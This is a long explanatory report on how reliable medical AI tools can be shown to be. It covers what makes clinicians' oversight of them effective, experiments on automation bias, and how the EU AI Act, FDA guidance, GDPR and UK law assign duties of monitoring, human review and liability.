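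Engineers had hoped to get around this by having several independently written programs vote on each decision. If each program fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will rarely fail together. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can show the failures are independent without the same impossible amount of testing. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986), 27 separately written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. The same objection applies to an AI and a physician who reviews its work. If the AI makes a serious mistake in 1% of cases and the physician misses a tenth of those mistakes, one gets through in every 1,000 cases on average. But when both rely on the same incomplete pharmacy record, the physician may miss nearly all of them.

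Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They considered what someone with no initial opinion about a system's failure rate should believe after it has run for t hours without failing. If we express that initial ignorance in a natural way, the chance that the system survives another s hours is t/(t + s), which is one half when s equals t. By this reasoning, a service that has renewed 30,000 prescriptions without a fatal mistake has only an even chance of renewing the next 30,000 without one. For a 99% chance, it would need a clean record 99 times as long as the period ahead.

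People usually start with other evidence, which can improve these odds. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could ever justify confidence in a rate of one failure per billion hours, and preferred designs that don't require software to be so reliable. Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, for example, has a simpler, software-free protection system in case the computerised one fails.

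Few medical decisions need to be as reliable as an aircraft. Doctors make fatal prescribing errors too, and it would be odd to ban a tool that makes fewer of them. However, a faulty update can affect thousands of patients before the first falls ill, and a low average error rate is weak evidence that this won't happen.

The remaining evidence has to come from the system's design and from deliberate attempts to make it fail. Doctronic's software is not allowed to renew controlled substances, whatever the patient types. A short rule that blocks every drug outside an approved list can enforce this, and a programmer can check such a rule completely, which nobody can do with a learned system. Limiting the amount dispensed also helps, because a physician or pharmacist has a chance to correct a mistaken 30-day renewal sooner than a 90-day one.

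Deliberate testing can also cover rare cases much faster than waiting for them to occur. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from a patient on a blood thinner who has early signs of internal bleeding. A random sample of 1,000 requests would include about one such patient. Testers could instead invent 1,000 such patients, and if the software escalated every case, its error rate on these patients would be below 0.3%, or fewer than three errors per million requests overall. The calculation holds only if the invented patients resemble real ones, and real patients may describe their symptoms vaguely or leave them out.

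Testers also have to think of a danger before they can test for it. Being able to read the model can help, as it did with the pneumonia patients who had asthma, and so can deliberately attacking the software. In Utah, an outside team attacked Doctronic's system and found potential weaknesses, although the state judged that they were unlikely to harm ordinary users.

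## What makes human oversight effective?

Testing and monitoring can show that an AI tool is making mistakes, but they protect patients only if someone is able and willing to act on the results. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that such a person has to meet.

### Four conditions

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. A person can do this reliably only if some action would avert the harm, and if they know about that action, can carry it out and want to.

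- *Causal power* means that the overseer can change what the system does or what follows from it. A broken stop button gives no such power, and neither does a right to object if colleagues ignore every objection.
- *Epistemic access* means knowing enough to recognise the risk and choose a response. The overseer can be unsure or ignorant about much else.
- *Self-control* means being able to decide on an action and follow through. People lose it when they are drunk or exhausted, or when the job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
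- *Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other interests. A racist who supervises a university's admissions software could use the power to override it against applicants of colour.

According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the risk. An overseer who lacks one of them is therefore not effective and, in that respect, not to blame. All four conditions are matters of degree, and they do not say how much of each is enough, so a hospital could easily decide that its own arrangements are sufficient.

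A 2026 commentary by Davy van de Sande and colleagues, summarised in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, lists similar conditions: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. A hospital can measure time more easily than self-control, but this list omits motivation, so a radiologist paid by the scan could meet all four conditions and still rush.

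### A radiologist with a full worklist

Suppose the radiologist has 200 screening mammograms to read in four hours, or 72 seconds for each. If her software performs as it did in the Swedish trial, about one in 1,000 of the images without a top risk score shows a cancer that she could find. She will come across one about every five sessions.

She has causal power over the image in front of her, because she can call the woman back whatever score the software gives. She has little power over the software itself, because she cannot change its threshold or switch it off, and her fault reports achieve nothing if nobody reads them. If the hospital lets the software report clearly normal images on its own, she has no power over those results because she never sees them.

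Her knowledge has similar limits. She can compare an image with the woman's earlier scans if 72 seconds gives her enough time, but she can't tell from a single image that the software has been missing more cancers since last week's update.

Self-control is the condition the radiologist is most likely to fail. She can resolve to study every low-scoring image closely, but few people could keep this up for four hours when almost all of the images are normal. The fault is mainly in the job, since a more conscientious radiologist would also lose concentration, only later.

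She wants to find cancers, so her intentions mostly fit. But she also has to clear the worklist, and Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly. She may take more care if she expects to have to justify her decisions, but Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may stop overriding it.

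The radiologist can therefore oversee individual readings fairly well early in the session, but she cannot oversee the software's overall performance at any time of day.

### Meaningful human control

An older standard, meaningful human control, came out of the debate about autonomous weapons. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the moral reasons that matter in the situation. For example, a weapon would have to respond to the difference between soldiers and civilians. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what it can do and to recognise that they may rightly be held to account.

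That person may be a designer who is absent when the system acts, so this standard and the four conditions can lead to different conclusions.

The software that reports normal mammograms without a radiologist is under meaningful human control if it responds to signs of cancer as a good radiologist would, and if the head of the screening programme understands its limits and answers for it. But nobody can stop it from missing a particular woman's cancer, so no overseer meets the four conditions for that risk. The hospital's safety team might still meet them for a gradual rise in missed cancers.

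A radiologist might also know the software well and have plenty of time, but sign off every low-scoring image unread because she wants to go home. Someone who understands the system is answerable for each report, and the software usually responds to the right signs, so there is a good case that both of the 2018 conditions hold. Sterz and colleagues would call her oversight ineffective because of her intentions, and would also hold her fully responsible.

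The verdicts can also differ the other way round. A night technician who suspends the software whenever an alarm sounds may know enough to deal with the fault that the alarm detects. But tracing fails if nobody understands what the software can do. How often this happens depends on what counts as understanding. If it requires knowing which features the model relies on, almost no learned system passes, because even its makers cannot tell. A thoroughly tested system can pass if it is enough to know where the system works well and where it does not.

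The four conditions are a better test for a hospital that wants to know whether its reviewers will catch mistakes, because a system can be under meaningful human control even when nobody is available to stop an error. That older standard is more useful for decisions that nobody reviews, because somebody should still have to answer for them.

### When oversight is a formality

Many official policies call for human oversight without any evidence that people can provide it. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies, some of which restrict fully automated decisions while others require human discretion. Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, and that the policies may therefore do harm by letting an agency adopt a faulty algorithm and reassure the public that an official will catch its mistakes.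 Green wants agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit that evidence for public approval.

A hospital could meet part of this demand fairly cheaply by slipping old mammograms with known cancers that the software missed into its radiologists' worklists and counting how many of the cancers they find.

When oversight fails, the overseer often gets the blame. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such people "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, whereas a human operator can absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They made fatal errors,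 but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), an analysis in the *BMJ*, argues that medicine is making the same mistake by shifting responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. In its opening example, an endocrinologist sees what looks like a harmless cyst on a patient's thyroid ultrasound, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may undergo unnecessary treatment. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable if the AI turns out to be right.

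The endocrinologist therefore has a reason to give in even if she is confident in her own judgement. This may partly explain why some radiology residents followed a wrong AI estimate instead of their own correct grade.

Software companies often add the clinician late in the design. According to Habli, Sujan and Lawton (2024), in *Moving beyond the AI sales pitch*, this leaves the clinician with an awkward choice between rechecking everything and stepping back to trust the AI, and she may end up with the moral and legal responsibility either way. They add that people seem to blame clinicians even for stopping an AI from doing something non-standard.

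*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) quotes a 2024 policy from the US Federation of State Medical Boards that makes physicians accountable for any harm from their use of AI, while accepting that they may be unable to explain how the AI reached its advice. One defence of this policy is that the physician chose to use the tool and an injured patient needs someone to hold to account. But if the physician could not have recognised the error, Sterz and colleagues' account implies that she was not morally responsible for it.

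### What is lost without the reviewer

The best reply to these critics is that human review is the only check on some errors, so a reviewer who catches only 40% of a tool's errors still catches some that would otherwise be missed. Habli and colleagues note that clinicians can see how ill a patient looks and ask about symptoms, while an algorithm that reads electronic records can do neither. In the Swedish trial, radiologists found 36 cancers in women whose images did not get the top risk score. If nobody had read those images, the women would have received normal results.

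But a reviewer can also change correct outputs into wrong ones. Let r be the share of correct outputs that she spoils. With p again as the tool's error rate and q as the share of errors that she corrects, she removes p × q errors per case and adds (1 − p) × r. If all errors do equal harm, she improves the results only when

r < p × q / (1 − p).

The more accurate an AI tool is, the more easily a human reviewer can make its results worse. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the tool's errors. If the tool is wrong in 10% of cases, she does more good than harm as long as she wrongly changes fewer than 5.6% of its correct outputs. If it is wrong in 1% of cases, she has to wrongly change fewer than about 0.5%.

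Experimental evidence fits this pattern. Medical Economics cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, in which adding a person tended to reduce performance when the AI alone was better than the person alone. The calculation changes if errors differ in seriousness. If each error a reviewer corrects would do ten times as much harm as each one she introduces, her review does net harm only when she introduces more than ten errors for every one she corrects.

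The reply is therefore strongest when the clinician has information the tool lacks, and weaker when she only re-examines the same image.

Habli and colleagues describe an alternative called decision referral. The AI decides the cases where it has high certainty, clinicians decide the rest, and nobody rechecks the AI's decisions. Sterz and colleagues mention conformal prediction, a technique that could support this. The software produces a set of possible diagnoses instead of just one. Developers first run it on cases with known answers and adjust the sets until they contain the right diagnosis at a chosen rate, such as 95%. In use, the software decides if the set contains a single diagnosis, and a clinician chooses if it contains several.

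The 95% figure is an average over cases like those used to set up the system, so a new scanner could invalidate it. Decision referral may also save less time than one would expect from the number of automated cases, because the AI takes the easy cases that clinicians already handle quickly. Since no clinician rechecks the cases the AI decides, someone else has to find out how often it is wrong.

### What others can do for the clinician

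Gaube and colleagues' 2026 framework has three layers of oversight: reviewing individual cases, monitoring performance, and enforcing rules and contracts. In the third layer, a hospital compliance officer might use patients' reports to insist that a model's makers retrain it.

The framework also lists five conditions to check for each overseer: the relevant information must be available; the overseer must notice it, interpret it correctly, and have the authority and skill to act; and a workable intervention must exist. A safety team can meet all five for a slow rise in missed cancers, which the radiologist cannot do, but only the radiologist can meet them for the report she is about to sign.

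This suggests a division of labour:

| Task | Who can best do it |
|---|---|
| Compare the training and test patients with the hospital's own | The developer and a hospital committee, before purchase and after each update |
| Count cancers missed by the software | The hospital, with a cancer registry that records later diagnoses |
| Detect faults that affect many hospitals slightly | A registry or regulator that pools their data |
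| Restrict or suspend the software | The hospital committee |
| Decide whether an output fits this patient | The clinician |

Pooling hospitals' results can reveal faults that no hospital could detect by itself. Suppose a hospital passes 10,000 mammograms a year as normal and later learns that ten of the women had cancers that the software missed. A rise to 13 could easily be due to chance, because the count typically varies by about three from year to year. Across 20 such hospitals, the same rise would take the total from 200 to 260, while chance would typically change it by only about 14. The pooled figures could still hide a serious fault at one hospital, so each hospital also has to monitor its own results.

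If others do this work well, the clinician needs to know what the tool is for, which patients it is unsuitable for, which mistakes it tends to make, what information it lacks and whom to tell when it goes wrong. She does not need to study the training data. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) reports an argument by two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, that she must also weigh the patient's circumstances, accept risk and take responsibility for the outcome herself, however accurate AI becomes. That seems right for the choice of treatment, but it would be unfair to hold her responsible for a fault that only the hospital or the developer could have detected.

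When oversight is divided, each party may assume that another is doing it. Gaube and colleagues found this risk with just two designated overseers when they tried out their framework on a hiring system. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) calls the wider problem in medicine an "accountability vacuum", because hospitals, developers and regulators often have no clear agreement on who validates, monitors and corrects a system. Agyei proposes assigning duties for every stage of a system's life, including investigating incidents and providing redress for patients.

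Researchers have given governance and monitoring relatively little attention. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 papers, found that 24 proposed making the AI's reasoning accessible to clinicians. Only six proposed governance frameworks with defined roles, and six proposed continued monitoring for a decline in performance.

### What improves oversight in tests

One popular idea is for clinicians to make their own judgement before they see the AI's, so that its answer does not bias them. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026). They had 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The participants read that the AI had learned from 8,425 recordings of 1,500 people aged up to 21, and that it had been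 96% accurate in tests. The researchers then lowered its accuracy from 90% on the first ten sounds to 60% on the second ten, 50% on the third ten and zero on the last ten.

Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Judging before seeing the AI's answer did not help overall. In the last block, participants who judged first got 52% right, when random guessing would have got about 50%, and those who saw the AI's answer at the start got 65%.

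The participants who judged first gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones, but they did not get worse at judging the sounds unaided. They lost confidence in themselves sooner than they lost trust in the AI, and Schlicker and colleagues suspect that the 96% figure led these participants to doubt their own judgement. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly about changes.

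A real malfunction might look quite different. The researchers always made the AI worse in the same order, and in the last block they also paired each sound with a picture of another recording, which may have confused people. Nearly half of the participants had no professional experience. Judging first might also help clinicians keep their skills, which this experiment could not show. Still, the results undermine the assumption that a clinician with an independent opinion will stick to it. They also show the danger of displaying an accuracy figure that is no longer true. The ChatGPT trial with traffic-light cues instead gave physicians a separate warning for each case.

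In another experiment, changing what clinicians were told about their responsibility had a larger effect. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) gave 96 physicians in China ten written cases. The physicians made a diagnosis, saw advice from GPT-5.2, and could change their diagnosis if the advice differed from it. Liu and Wu randomly assigned the physicians to four groups of 24, which differed in what they read about how physicians and AI developers share responsibility.

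| What physicians read | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about responsibility | 59.2% | 15 points |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% | 19 points |
| Responsibility is shared equally | 49.6% | 38 points |
| Cues about responsibility when physician and AI disagree | 71.7% | 4 points |

The cues at points of disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points compared with no message (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Telling physicians they were fully responsible made no clear difference, though the trial was too small to rule out a change of up to nine points either way. This is some evidence against the idea that physicians will supervise AI better if they carry all the blame. But a message on a screen is a weak substitute for the threat of a lawsuit, which might make physicians more careful or merely more defensive.

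Some of the improvement may have come from physicians accepting good advice rather than catching more of the AI's mistakes. Physicians who saw the cues changed their diagnoses more often than those who read nothing about responsibility, which could have raised accuracy if GPT-5.2 was usually right. Changing diagnoses more often cannot fully explain the improvement, however, because physicians in the equal-responsibility group also did so and had the lowest accuracy. The cues also cannot help when the physician and the AI make the same mistake, because only disagreement triggers them. Liu and Wu add that physicians might start to ignore the cues over time.

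A third approach is to improve the overseer's job. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups of psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistakes the AI tended to make, or to focus on borderline grades. They also wanted a clear role, some insight into how the AI reached its grades, a meaningful contribution to the work and contact with other overseers.

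Faas and colleagues combined these wishes with a model of good work, in which jobs should be stimulating, let people develop mastery, give them some control, connect them with others and make tolerable demands. For the radiologist, this might mean shorter sessions, a mix of easy and difficult images, and regular feedback on cancers that she and the software missed. The workshops did not test whether such changes help people catch more errors. Some participants also liked to concentrate on answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which may not be the ones the AI gets wrong.

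## What do laws and regulators require of operators?

The law partly determines how hospitals, makers and clinicians share the work of oversight. Some rules require people to know enough about a system before they use it. Others require them to monitor it, or require a person to make the decision or be able to change it.

| Rule | Knowledge of the system | Monitoring in use | A human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
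| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Makers must supply instructions that cover capabilities and limits | Makers and operators must both monitor | Someone must be able to override or stop the system, but need not approve each output |
| US test that exempts some decision-support software from device regulation | Clinicians must be able to review the basis of a recommendation | Not covered | Clinicians must not rely mainly on the software |
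| US certification of health-record software | Makers must disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool, until about the end of 2026 | Makers must manage the tool's risks, until the same time | Not covered |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations must explain automated decisions to the people affected | Not covered | Required for significant decisions, with exceptions |
| UK data protection law since February 2026 | Organisations must inform the people affected | Not covered | Available on request afterwards; required beforehand for decisions based on health data, with exceptions |

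Only the EU AI Act covers all three, and its main duties do not apply yet.

### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The Act's heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Some of these stand alone, such as software that ranks job applicants. Others are products, or safety components of products, that already need outside certification, including most diagnostic software. The Act calls an operator such as a hospital a "deployer" and the software's maker a "provider".

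The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for those built into products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. It cites late technical standards and member states' delays in setting up the authorities that will enforce the rules.

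Many hospitals will not have to comply even then. If the first unit of a system reaches the market before the relevant date, the high-risk duties apply only if its design later changes significantly. Vara's mode for reporting normal mammograms without a radiologist is already certified, so it could remain exempt for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

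This exemption gives makers a reason to leave an ageing model unchanged while the hospital's patients and scanners keep changing. European medical device law limits the harm because it already requires makers to monitor their products after sale and correct faults. But the amended Act does not specify whether retraining a model on newer data counts as a significant change in design.

Medical devices may get further exemptions. By August 2027 the European Commission has to specify where existing product law protects people at least as well as the Act does, and it can then limit the Act's matching requirements. It can limit the rules on information and on design for oversight, but not the hospital's own duties.

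### What makers must tell operators

Article 13 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", and to come with clear and complete instructions (*Article 13*, online copy by RGPD). The Act's preamble sets a more ambitious aim, that deployers understand how the system works and what its strengths and limitations are (*Recital 72*, online copy by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

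The instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may cause harm. They must include information about the training data only "when appropriate". The Act puts most of the responsibility for training data on the maker, whose data must meet the Act's quality criteria, and the hospital mostly receives the results of that work.

This is probably the right balance for an individual radiologist, since clinicians seem to make better use of a warning about likely errors than of raw facts about training. A hospital committee needs more information. If the hospital treats many women who have had breast surgery, the committee has to find out whether the training and test data included such women, but the words "when appropriate" would allow a reluctant maker to refuse to tell them.

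The Act also contains a duty of AI literacy, which has applied since February 2025 to anyone who provides or deploys AI, whatever the risk. At first, employers had to ensure as far as possible that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. Since July 2026, they only have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The European Union explained that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and was a burden, especially on small companies.

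The change weakens a duty that was already vague. A hospital could now comply by offering a short online course, without checking whether anyone learned to recognise the software's mistakes. The old wording might not have achieved much more, since physicians with 20 hours of AI training still followed many of the errors planted in ChatGPT's output.

For a time, the United States went further than Europe. The proposal AHRQ described, to give clinicians information about training data, became a binding rule. From January 2025, federally certified health-record software had to give users 31 "source attributes" for any predictive tool it offered, such as a sepsis alert. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these included who had built and paid for the tool, its training data, its intended patients, its known risks, and how its developers had validated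 it and would monitor it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

On 26 October 2026 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification scheme, adopted a rule, HTI-5, that removes both requirements. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, also reports that the final version eliminates these "model cards". Most of the rule (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026) takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October, and the rest on 1 January 2027.

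ONC proposed removing 34 of the scheme's 60 criteria but removed only 14, and Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes the result as significantly scaled back. ONC still removed the requirement to disclose training data. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, ONC cited the government's policy of deregulating AI and a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed this removal.

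The point about clinical utility has some support, since facts about training changed few decisions in the experiments with physicians. But those experiments tested clinicians deciding about one patient at a time, whereas a hospital can use the same facts to decide whether to buy a tool, what to test first and which patients to exclude. For example, a hospital that knew from the start that Epic's sepsis model used antibiotic orders would have had good reason to test the accuracy of predictions the model made before doctors acted.

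Hospitals can still demand the information in their contracts, though small clinics may not get it.

### Monitoring after release

Article 26 of the AI Act sets out what the hospital itself has to do. As European Commission's *Article 26* gives the text, deployers must:

- use the system according to its instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
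- make sure that the input data, where they control it, are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose;
- monitor the system's operation on the basis of the instructions;
- suspend the system and inform the maker and the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk;
- report serious incidents immediately;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

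The duty to suspend matters most for patients, because it lets a hospital act on a suspicion before anyone has proved harm. The duty to monitor is less definite. It depends on the maker's instructions, so a hospital may have little to do if they don't call for much monitoring. The article sets no error rate at which a hospital must act and does not require it to compare the software's outputs with later outcomes.

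Six months is also too short a time to keep logs from screening. A cancer that the software missed may be found a year or more after the mammogram, by which time the hospital could lawfully have deleted the record of what the software did. But the article does require a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", so a screening programme should keep its logs at least until the next round of screening, and preferably longer.

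Makers must separately collect data on how their systems perform after sale, under a written plan. The European Commission was to impose a standard template for these plans, but the 2026 amendments removed that power. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Makers will be able to fit the plan to their product, but a hospital that uses ten tools may find the makers' reports hard to compare.

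In the United States, monitoring after release relies more on reports of harm. Makers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions that involve their devices, and hospitals must report deaths that a device may have caused. This works for failures that are easy to notice, such as an infusion pump breaking down in front of a nurse. When software misses a faint tumour, the patient may not learn of her cancer until much later, and her doctors may not connect it with the software. The reports also can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many errors went unreported.

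Makers can ask the FDA to approve planned changes in advance. They submit a plan that describes, for example, how they will retrain a model and what tests the new version must pass. Once the FDA approves the plan, they can release updates that stay within it. This process provides evidence about each new version, but less about whether an unchanged model remains accurate as the patients change. The FDA does not generally require makers to keep measuring accuracy in every hospital that uses their software.

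### What the human overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things that the assigned overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

1. understand the system's capacities and limitations properly and monitor its operation, so that they can detect anomalies and unexpected performance;
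2. remain aware of automation bias;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or override its output, in any particular situation;
5. intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Of the four conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues, the list mainly covers power over the system and knowledge of it, and barely covers self-control or motives. A radiologist could have an override button and a good manual but still have too little time to check the system's output carefully if she has to read 200 mammograms before lunch. The "necessary support" in Article 26 might oblige her hospital to give her more time, but the Act does not define the term.

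Article 14 does not require a person to approve every output. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the way people use it, so the article seems to allow software to report normal mammograms on its own. But when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, the Act requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

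Such rules are hard to enforce. The second item on the list, for example, requires makers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, and a maker might argue that a warning in the manual does this. But Parasuraman and Manzey's review suggests that an overseer could be fully aware of the bias and still follow wrong advice.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) observes that traditional compliance testing cannot easily assess requirements like these. An inspector can quickly check that the warning is in the manual, but finding out whether oversight works requires testing the overseers with known errors, and repeating the test when the software or the workload changes. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires such a test, which leaves the Act open to Green's criticism of oversight policies. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda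 and South Africa already have similar but less specific oversight requirements.

### The FDA's test of independent review

In the United States, whether the FDA regulates decision-support software depends partly on whether clinicians can judge its recommendations for themselves. In 2016 Congress excluded some of this software from the definition of a medical device. According to CITI Program, a training organisation, the software must meet four conditions to be excluded. It must not analyse medical images or signals, must display or analyse medical information, must support a health professional's decisions, and must let her independently review the basis for its recommendations so that she does not rely primarily on them.

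The radiologist's screening software fails the first condition, so it is a device no matter how well she can review it. A program that suggests an antibiotic based on a patient's written record might be exempt.

According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends meeting the fourth condition by having the software or its label state the intended use, the intended patients and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how the makers developed and validated the algorithm. The exemption thus depends on the maker informing the clinician beforehand, and the law then treats the clinician as the safeguard.

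The FDA revised its guidance twice in January 2026, and the current version is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency now considers time pressure when judging whether software meets the condition of independent review. Software for time-critical decisions may fail this condition because the clinician has no time to examine the reasons. The FDA will also consider how automated the software is, according to National Law Review.

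This is an improvement because the test now depends partly on whether a person could really do the review. But Covington points out that the FDA has not defined "time-critical". According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the agency also now tolerates exempt software that offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Previously, such software had to offer a list. A single recommendation is quicker to read, but it gives a busy clinician fewer alternatives to consider.

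According to Covington, the revised guidance does not address AI, which leaves a difficult question about how the legal test applies to learned systems. A clinician can review the basis of a rule-based recommendation by reading the guideline behind it. With an opaque model, she can learn who was in the training data and how accurate the model was in validation, but not why it recommended this drug for this patient. If a description of development and validation is enough to meet the legal test, she may rely on a model whose reasoning she cannot check. If it is not enough, few opaque models should qualify.

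The test also concerns what the makers intend and what the clinician could do, and does not require evidence that clinicians actually review the basis. In the myeloma experiment, many physicians followed a prediction before they knew anything about how the model was built or tested.

### When is a decision automated?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. To base such a decision on health data, an organisation needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

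Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so operators could easily avoid it if any human click counted as involvement. European data protection authorities therefore advised in 2018 that anyone reviewing a decision must have the authority and competence to change it and must consider the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard in 2023 to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after software flagged possible fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their part in the decisions was little more than symbolic.

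The leading case in the EU's highest court, also from 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that gave lenders a score for each applicant and argued that the lenders made the decisions. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. This matters for medicine because the court looked beyond who formally made the decision. If radiologists sign off every low-scoring mammogram unread, a patient could argue that the software made the decision. It is uncertain how far the ruling extends, because courts might treat a hospital that scores its own patients differently from a separate credit agency.

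In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a cheap contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. This right covers only the decision about her, so she cannot use it to find out how often the system is wrong.

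Britain has loosened its version of these rules. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, says the regulator sees the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An organisation may now automate most significant decisions if it informs people and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions based on health data remain restricted, so hospitals gain less from the change than lenders or employers.

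The new law defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. By that standard, a physician who reviews a prescription renewal only after it takes effect, as Utah plans for its later phases, is not meaningfully involved in the decision.

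The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, published draft guidance on the new articles in March 2026. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) acknowledges evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Ministers can define "meaningful human involvement" further in regulations, and Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act’s Reform Pillars* advises organisations to watch for such regulations.

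These data protection rules come closer than the FDA's test to addressing what the human actually does. But even a reviewer with authority, competence and all the data can miss most of a system's errors. A court that examines the procedure will not discover this unless somebody has measured how many errors the reviewer misses.

### Who is liable when the tool or the clinician is wrong?

Most countries have no special rule for who pays when a clinician and an AI tool disagree. An injured patient who sues the clinician usually has to show that the care fell below the accepted professional standard and that this failure caused the injury.

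| | The tool was right | The tool was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The clinician followed it** | The advice did no injury, so there is normally no claim | She may be liable if a competent colleague would have noticed the error |
| **The clinician overrode it** | She may be liable if a competent colleague would have accepted the advice | The override prevented an injury, so there is normally no claim |

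The standard of care therefore matters more than whether the physician followed the tool. W. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen pointed out in 2019 that American physicians are legally safest if they follow an AI when it recommends standard care and ignore it when it recommends something unusual. This incentive protects patients from strange mistakes but discourages physicians from using a tool where it could improve on current practice.

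Jurors may be more forgiving. In 2021 Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked 2,000 American adults to judge a physician whose patient was harmed after the physician accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a drug dose. Participants judged the physician more reasonable for accepting advice to give standard care. Rejecting advice to give a non-standard dose did not have a similar effect. Participants read a short scenario online, without hearing from lawyers or expert witnesses who might have influenced them.

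When a radiologist overrides a flag, the software's record of that flag can count against her. In a later experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality when an AI had detected it. She may therefore order extra tests for flags she thinks are false, as the endocrinologist with the thyroid scan might. The record can also help her if it shows that the software missed the abnormality too.

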